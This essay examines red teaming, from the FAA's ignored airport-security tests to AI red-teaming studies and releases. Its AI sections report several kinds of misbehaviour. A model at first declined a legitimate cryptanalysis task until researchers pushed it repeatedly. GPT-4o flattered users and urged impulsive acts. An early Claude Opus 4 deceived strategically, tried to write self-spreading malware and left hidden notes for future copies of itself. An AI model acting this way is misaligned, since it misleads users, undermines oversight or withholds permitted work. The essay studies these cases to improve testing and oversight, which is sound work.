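A red team that attacks at full strength may teach the defenders very little. Steve Elson, a former Navy SEAL, told Zenko that the SEALs can break into almost any guarded site, but that defenders who face overwhelming force give up and stop learning. The SEALs therefore learned to start with a simple attack, let the defenders improve, and then attack again with a harder one.

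Skilled hackers have a related problem. When the National Security Agency's elite unit broke into military networks, commanders objected that no ordinary attacker was that good. The hackers responded by buying their malicious software on the open web and keeping screenshots of the purchase and of each step. Zenko told The Parallax that some red teamers have to "deskill themselves" in this way. Such a test is weak evidence of how the network would fare against a hostile government, so a target with such enemies needs a harder test as well.

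Red teams can also do real damage. One team, hurrying to finish a week-long test of a very large financial company on a Friday afternoon, escalated its attack too fast and shut down the company's networks for about 25 minutes.

For the New York City Marathon, the police hold a discussion, because they cannot stage a practice attack on the race and other people have much of the information they need. About 40 or 50 people meet at police headquarters, including regional commanders, the bomb squad, the FBI and the race organisers. The moderator might tell them that a drone has appeared over the Verrazzano-Narrows Bridge, followed by another that seems to be carrying a package. In another scenario, 100 to 200 runners faint and vomit as they turn up First Avenue, and the participants have to work out whether the water is tainted. They may use only the resources they would have at that moment.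 The police learned of the alternate finish lines through this discussion, which a break-in test would not have revealed.

Zenko now advises red teamers to use interviews or anonymous surveys to study an organisation's culture before they choose an exercise, because their first guess about what is wrong will probably be mistaken.

### Choosing methods for AI

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, makes a similar point about AI with the example of a bank vault. A bank worried about burglars should give its red team lockpicks, and one worried about someone talking their way in should give it personnel files. The wrong equipment leaves the bank with a false sense of security. CSET examined 23 tools for AI red teaming and found that each had built-in assumptions about the likely attacker. More than half used an AI model to score the answers, and none included a way for people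 to score them.

Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to look beyond the model. They distinguish micro-level red teaming, which tests a model for flaws, from macro-level red teaming, which questions the whole system that people build around it. The macro level has seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

At inception, before there is a system to attack, the red team asks whether the problem needs AI at all, who wants the project and why, whom it might hurt, and what the system must never do. Later it might ask whether the training data leave some groups out, whether staff have begun to ignore alarms because so many are false, or what happens to stored personal data when the system is retired. Findings at one level should guide work at the other, so that when the team finds a flaw in the model, it also re-examines how people will use it.

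Majumdar and colleagues don't use Zenko's terms, but in those terms the micro level is mostly vulnerability probing, and the questions asked at a project's inception are alternative analysis. The two kinds of work call for different people. Lawyers, managers and risk specialists can challenge the reasons for a project without being able to break a model. Majumdar and colleagues propose the framework but don't report testing it, and they concede that methods from computer security may not transfer well to AI, whose behaviour is less predictable.

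In 2025, Microsoft's AI red team published lessons from testing more than 100 generative AI products. The first was to understand what a system can do and where people will use it. Another was that testers don't need to compute gradients (use a model's internal mathematics to work out what input would make it fail). Simple methods can be enough, as Zenko's hackers also found, though Microsoft doesn't make this comparison. The team distinguished red teaming from benchmarking, which runs the same fixed set of tests on every model. It welcomed automation as a way to cover more risks but considered human involvement crucial.

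Other researchers also favour combining human and automated testing. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) summarises studies in which automated testing had broader coverage but missed context that people would notice.

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* proposes assigning some tasks to machines, some to people assisted by machines, and the rest to people alone.

People also shape automated tests through the instructions they write. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and then ran an experiment. They rewrote instructions from five real exercises to produce 45 versions and had the same AI attacker follow each version against five models, for a total of 22,500 attempts. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named the harm very broadly or very precisely than when they named it with intermediate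 precision. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they explicitly defined the harm. A high success rate does not mean that a test has covered the important risks, and Feffer and colleagues stress that instructions limit which harms a test can find.

### Whether machines can be creative

When asked about programs that scan software for weaknesses, Zenko told The Parallax in 2015 that machines were "just not as devious and resourceful and creative" as humans. He was right that these programs found only the kinds of flaw their programmers had designed them to find.

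Current AI models can do much more. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness in HAWK, a method for signing digital documents designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. It found a symmetry in the underlying mathematics that nobody had exploited, which halved the effective key size. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers withdrew it, according to Wetmore's *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026).

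The researcher who worked with the model knew theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this branch of cryptography. He or she mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked together. One considered the crucial idea and dismissed it as unworkable, but another took it up and made it work. This is a fair example of what Zenko hopes to gain from having someone else look at a problem, though Anthropic doesn't mention him.

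Zenko's remark is therefore out of date on resourcefulness and creativity, at least for technical problems of this kind. So is CSET's more recent judgement that generative AI struggles with creativity. HAWK is weaker evidence about deviousness, because working on a mathematical structure doesn't involve deceiving anyone.

In another Anthropic project, the same model was not sceptical enough of expert opinion. Asked to improve on the best attacks against a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher, it at first declined to try because it said experts had studied the cipher too thoroughly to leave anything to find. A researcher had to tell it several times to look for something new and to stop proposing easier targets. It then found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The model took about a week to come up with the idea, and two researchers needed nearly a month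 to convince themselves it was correct.

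## Acting on findings and deciding how much to test

A red team can find serious faults and still change very little, as may have happened with the young engineers who beat American missile defences using commercial parts. Zenko's fifth principle, "be willing to hear bad news and act on it", is advice to the institution that receives the findings. His sixth, "red team just enough, but no more", is about how often that institution should use a red team.

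### What makes a finding usable

At the Council on Foreign Relations launch, an audience member asked how to stop a red team from reporting a thousand findings when he could deal with only ten or twenty. Zenko replied that most leaders want to hear "the three things I really need to do and why". He said the final report should list the findings in order of priority, with concrete remedies and a timeline for the institution to carry them out.

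The order of priority comes from scoping. Red teamers told Zenko that this first conversation can feel like a therapy session, because many business leaders have never decided what matters most to them, which might be customers' data, market share, quarterly earnings or keeping their own job. The red team should spend most of its time on that priority. It also needs to learn what the institution can afford. Zenko would not tell a company with a small budget about the most advanced malware, since it could do nothing with the information. That is sensible, but a leader who hears only about affordable repairs may think the other dangers don't exist, so the red team should at least mention in its report what it left out.

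Dates matter because some repairs take much more time and money than others. Zenko told students on the Council on Foreign Relations call that a bad weakness in a computer network might take six months and a lot of money to fix, while other weaknesses need only some staff training or a change of settings. An institution that can tell them apart can start on the quick, cheap repairs at once.

Ranking faults is hard because a trivial one can lead to something valuable. Criminals got into the retailer Target's network through a contractor that controlled the heating and cooling in its stores. Zenko said that when Verizon later tested the network, its testers reached payment-card data in one store through a deli meat slicer in another. Ranking devices by importance would not have put the slicer near the top, so a red team has to rank each fault by what an attacker could reach from it.

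Zenko wants red teams to offer concrete remedies but says they shouldn't write the replacement plan. Testers can easily follow both rules in a vulnerability probe, where they can recommend a better lock without redesigning the building. This is harder in alternative analysis, where they may find that the whole strategy is wrong and no smaller remedy exists.

### Why an ignored red team does harm

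Zenko's rule is that nobody should commission a red team without being interested in its findings. If a senior vice president leaves the report in an in-tray, the staff learn that this boss doesn't listen to challenges, and they lose heart. Most people who keep quiet at work already think speaking up is pointless, and seeing a red team ignored confirms this belief. Cancian adds that red teams do no good when leaders use them as cover for a decision already made.

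A leader may still reject a finding. Zenko says red teams add insight but never settle a decision, and he thinks a leader can welcome criticism while warning that it may not change anything. Staff can probably accept a refusal that comes with reasons much more easily than silence.

### The aviation red team before September 2001

Zenko says the most heartbreaking case in his book is the red team of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. The FAA set up the team after a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988. The team's agents tried to get dummy bombs and weapons past airport security, as terrorists would.

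Bogdan Dzakovic, who had been one of the red team's leaders since 1995, described the results to the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks (*Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic*, 2003).

| What the red team tested | Result | What the FAA did, according to Dzakovic |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy bombs in checked baggage at a large European airport, 1996 | All 31 reached American aircraft | Fixed nothing, ordered no retest, and ended such tests at foreign airports |
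| Controls on entry to secure areas at a large US airport, 1998 | The team got in about 85% of the time | Fixed nothing and never tested these controls again at any airport |
| Security at a large US airport crowded with cruise passengers, 1997–98 | Security failed every test | Ordered him not to write a report and to stop testing there |

The FAA's local offices also tested passenger checkpoints. Where a local office reported that screeners caught 90% of test objects, the red team would find that they caught about 10%.

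In August 1999, Dzakovic's boss told the team to warn the local office a couple of days before each secret test of the machines that scan baggage for explosives. At the next two airports, the screeners caught everything. Dzakovic then stopped giving warnings, and results fell back to their usual low level. Two airports are a small sample, but the contrast suggests that the equipment could work and that people used it properly only when they expected a test.

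Dzakovic had a grievance by the time he testified, because the Transportation Security Administration, which took over airport security after the attacks, had put him to work punching holes in paper. But Mead, the Transportation Department's inspector general (its internal investigator), had found similar weaknesses. He reported in *Statement Before the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States* (Mead, 2003) that his staff had entered secure areas in 68% of their tests at eight major airports in 1998 and 1999, and had boarded aircraft 117 times.

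The FAA had little power to make anyone act on such results, because it didn't employ the screeners. Airlines paid for screening and usually gave the contract to the lowest bidder. Mead said fast-food restaurants in airports often paid better starting wages, and turnover among screeners ran as high as 400% a year. When screeners failed a test, the FAA could write a letter or propose a small fine, which Zenko says arbitration cut to almost nothing.

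The Associated Press' *New focus on airport security*, an analysis of 19,532 enforcement actions from 1990 to 2000, supports this. The FAA proposed fines in only 26% of cases and sought $28.5 million in total, or about $5,600 per proposed fine. After an undercover agent walked into a secure area at Detroit's airport in 1998, the agency asked for $11,000 and settled for $6,000. One aviation lawyer said it was cheaper for airlines to pay the fines than to fix the problem.

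A lasting remedy had to change how airlines hired and trained screeners. Congress told the FAA in 1996 to certify screening companies. The FAA gave notice of a rule in early 1997, withdrew the notice in 1998, gave notice again in 2000, and was ready to publish the final rule in the week of 10 September 2001. Meanwhile, a remedy could count as complete on paper, as when GAO, the audit agency of Congress, closed one of its recommendations on screeners as implemented after the FAA approved a plan in September 2000.

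### What the Office of Special Counsel found

Dzakovic filed a complaint about a month after the attacks. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2003), which handles disclosures by federal whistleblowers, had the inspector general investigate. The investigators found no evidence for his claim that officials had deliberately covered up the results, but they confirmed that the red team had consistently reported high failure rates and that its work had generally not led to lasting improvement. The Special Counsel concluded that the FAA had "grossly mismanaged" the programme and so created a substantial and specific danger to the public. Among other weaknesses, the FAA had no procedure for making sure anyone corrected the failures.

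Dzakovic rejects the finding on the cover-up. He says the inspector general's office didn't interview many of his witnesses and had turned him away when he brought it the same warnings before the attacks. Zenko's principle doesn't depend much on who is right, because an agency without a procedure for acting on findings can lose them even if nobody hides anything. The US Navy's submarine red team, by contrast, answered to an official who could order corrections.

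Zenko concedes that acting on the findings might not have prevented the attacks, though he thinks it would have made people more alert to the threat and improved the security culture. He is right to be cautious, because screeners who caught every gun and bomb could still have let the hijackers through. According to the Associated Press, the rules at the time allowed passengers to carry the box cutters that the hijackers are believed to have used.

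The case also complicates Zenko's advice not to commission a red team and then ignore its findings. Congress had ordered the FAA to make unannounced inspections, so the agency wasn't free to stop testing. If it had stopped, the public would have been no safer, and investigators would have had less evidence afterwards. The advice suits a company deciding whether to hire a red team better than it suits a regulator with a duty to the public.

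### Checkpoints in 2015 and General Motors

In 2003 the head of the Transportation Security Administration promised the Special Counsel that "the days of the old FAA Red Team are gone". The government now employed the screeners and could correct them directly. Yet in the 2015 tests, under this new system, 67 of 70 smuggling attempts succeeded. Zenko says the Department of Homeland Security took its testers from desk jobs, so they were probably not expert smugglers. We can't tell from this result whether screening had improved since the 1990s, because the testers and methods were different. But it suggests that giving one agency the power to act was not enough to keep checkpoints secure.

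People inside General Motors already knew about the faulty ignition switch. In Zenko's account of the law firm's inquiry, nobody said that safety didn't matter, but the board made it clear that quarterly profits came first. Managers controlled the engineers' wording and told them to set up committees and subcommittees that studied problems endlessly. A red team might have got the engineers' knowledge past their managers, but it would have taken it to the same board. Like the FAA, General Motors needed someone at the top who wanted to act, and a red team probably couldn't have supplied that.

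### Two warnings about AI models

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some of its expert testers had said before the release that the model "felt" slightly off. They were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and didn't name sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, but its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The company went with the users' reactions, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

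Users' reactions were a poor check for sycophancy, because people who reward flattery in their ratings will probably also like it in a trial. OpenAI had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this helped weaken the training signal that had kept sycophancy under control.

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and user trials over its testers. That mistake is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI gives no figures for how often its testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be harmless, and a company that stopped for every vague doubt would release very little. The testers were doing what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", which it distinguishes from red teaming. Still, their warning fell short of what Zenko asks of a finding, because they identified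 no specific fault and proposed no remedy. OpenAI has since added a test for sycophancy and said it will block a release over bad behaviour even when the evidence is a matter of judgement.

Anthropic received a much sharper warning about an early version of Claude Opus 4. It had hired Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, to examine that version, and it published Apollo's conclusions in the system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. Apollo found that this version engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. The model tried to write self-spreading malware and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these efforts would probably have failed in practice and that the model was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but still advised against deploying this version "either internally or externally".

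Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests. It attributed most of it to the model's willingness to obey harmful instructions in the system prompt, the text a developer gives a model before a conversation starts. It found that it had accidentally left the only dataset containing such instructions out of the training, though it doubts this was the only cause. Anthropic reports that, after several changes to the training, the model very rarely obeys such instructions. In one test, early versions almost always agreed to help sell sham medical products, while the final model did so about as rarely as previous Claude models.

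Anthropic did not have results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It judged from similar tests of its own that the model would now behave roughly like others already in use. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* argues that it was strange to hire Apollo, receive this advice and then not bring Apollo back to test the final version. Zenko's motto about grading one's own homework supports this criticism, because Anthropic both made the repair and checked it. Anthropic did at least retest, and it published both the advice and the fact that it lacked Apollo's results for the final model, so outsiders could object.

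Apollo examined an early version of Anthropic's model and gave specific examples with a clear recommendation, while OpenAI's testers had only an impression of a model that was nearly ready. This may explain why Anthropic acted and OpenAI didn't. Other possible reasons are that the behaviour Apollo reported was more alarming and that Anthropic's staff had already noticed it.

### What earlier AI developers did with their findings

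Feffer and colleagues examined six AI red-teaming exercises from the early 2020s, on models including Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4 and DeepMind's Gopher. All six revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, and none led to a decision not to release the model.

The developers proposed or made various repairs in response to the findings, but they often gave no details, so outsiders could not judge whether the repairs had worked. Only three of the exercises published examples of the harmful behaviour, and just one released its full set of 38,961 attacks. None disclosed its full cost. Feffer and colleagues drew their small sample from public reports and news stories, so the companies may have done more in private.

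Feffer and colleagues also describe a dilemma about who should judge a model's release. Internal testers have a conflict of interest and may never recommend blocking a model, while outsiders who would recommend it usually cannot enforce it. They suggest combining both groups and requiring disclosure of what each recommends.

Some developers have since disclosed more. In 2025 Anthropic's system card included an outside tester's advice against deployment, and OpenAI publicly explained why it had overridden its own testers. In 2026 METR studied Anthropic under terms that let it tell readers when the company had removed evidence. These examples come from only two companies and are weak evidence about the rest of the industry. In both 2025 cases the developer repaired or replaced a version and kept the model, so red teaming didn't stop either model altogether.

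### What "just enough" costs

A test of a company's computer network is fairly cheap, but a strategic review like the one Zenko proposed for the new bomber can cost millions. Red teaming also hurts morale. Members of a military staff may work side by side for 16 to 20 hours a day, so a critic who questions the mission is questioning everyone in the room. Answering a red team's questions also takes people away from their own work.

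Zenko wrote in 2025 that the most useful red teaming is "early and rare". A team should test an idea as soon as there is enough of it to evaluate, and only when the choice is new, complex and important. Early testing is easy to justify because people can still change the plan. The drawback of testing rarely is that a single big exercise can become too expensive to fail, as happened with Millennium Challenge 2002.

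This advice was for strategic decisions. For vulnerability probes, some of Zenko's own sources recommend repetition. The Navy SEALs start with a simple attack and return with a harder one, which requires testing the same site several times.

### Testing a model that keeps changing

AI developers can't rely on a single early test, because they keep changing the product. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Each update combined many small changes, and the company thinks that changes that had looked beneficial individually may have combined to cause the sycophancy. Microsoft's AI red team says its work is never complete, and Majumdar and colleagues want testing throughout a system's life.

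Simple arithmetic shows what repetition can achieve. Suppose a fault appears in 1% of attempts and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of missing it every time in *n* attempts is 0.99^*n*, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − 0.99^*n*.

If a fault appears once in 100 attempts, a tester who makes 299 attempts has just over a 95% chance of seeing it. Doubling the number to 598 raises the chance to about 99.8%, a gain of less than five percentage points. Rarer faults need many more attempts. If a fault appears once in 1,000 attempts, 299 attempts give only about a 26% chance of seeing it, and the tester would need 2,995 to reach 95%.

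The calculation covers only faults that the team's attempts can trigger. Suppose a model has two faults, each appearing in 1% of requests, but one only in English and the other only in a different language. A team that makes all 598 attempts in English will almost certainly find the first fault but cannot find the second. If it makes 299 attempts in each language, it has about a 90% chance of finding both.

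Testers don't always spread their efforts like this. Feffer and colleagues report that some people with limited time kept returning to the same type of harm because it was easy to produce. Their attempts were probably not independent either, since a reworded version of a failed request often fails for the same reason. A large number of attempts can therefore make a test look more thorough than it was.

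An update can also make old results unreliable, because new training may bring back a fault or create another. Teams can reasonably repeat low-effort automated probes after every update, and even 2,995 attempts is a modest number for a machine. Zenko's "rarely" fits a review of whether to build a product at all, which takes up senior people's time and has little new to examine until the plan changes.

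Deciding which updates deserve a full red team is still difficult. OpenAI reserves red teaming for its most advanced models and for products that bring new risks, which resembles Zenko's advice to save it for important choices. The company had expected the April update to be fairly subtle, and concluded afterwards that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch".

Even when testing is cheap, people still have to read the results, decide which faults matter and repair them. If a developer's automated tests find faults faster than its staff can deal with them, nobody will act on the extra findings, as happened with the FAA red team's reports. For automated probes, "just enough" probably depends less on the price of another thousand attempts than on how many faults the staff can fix before the next update.
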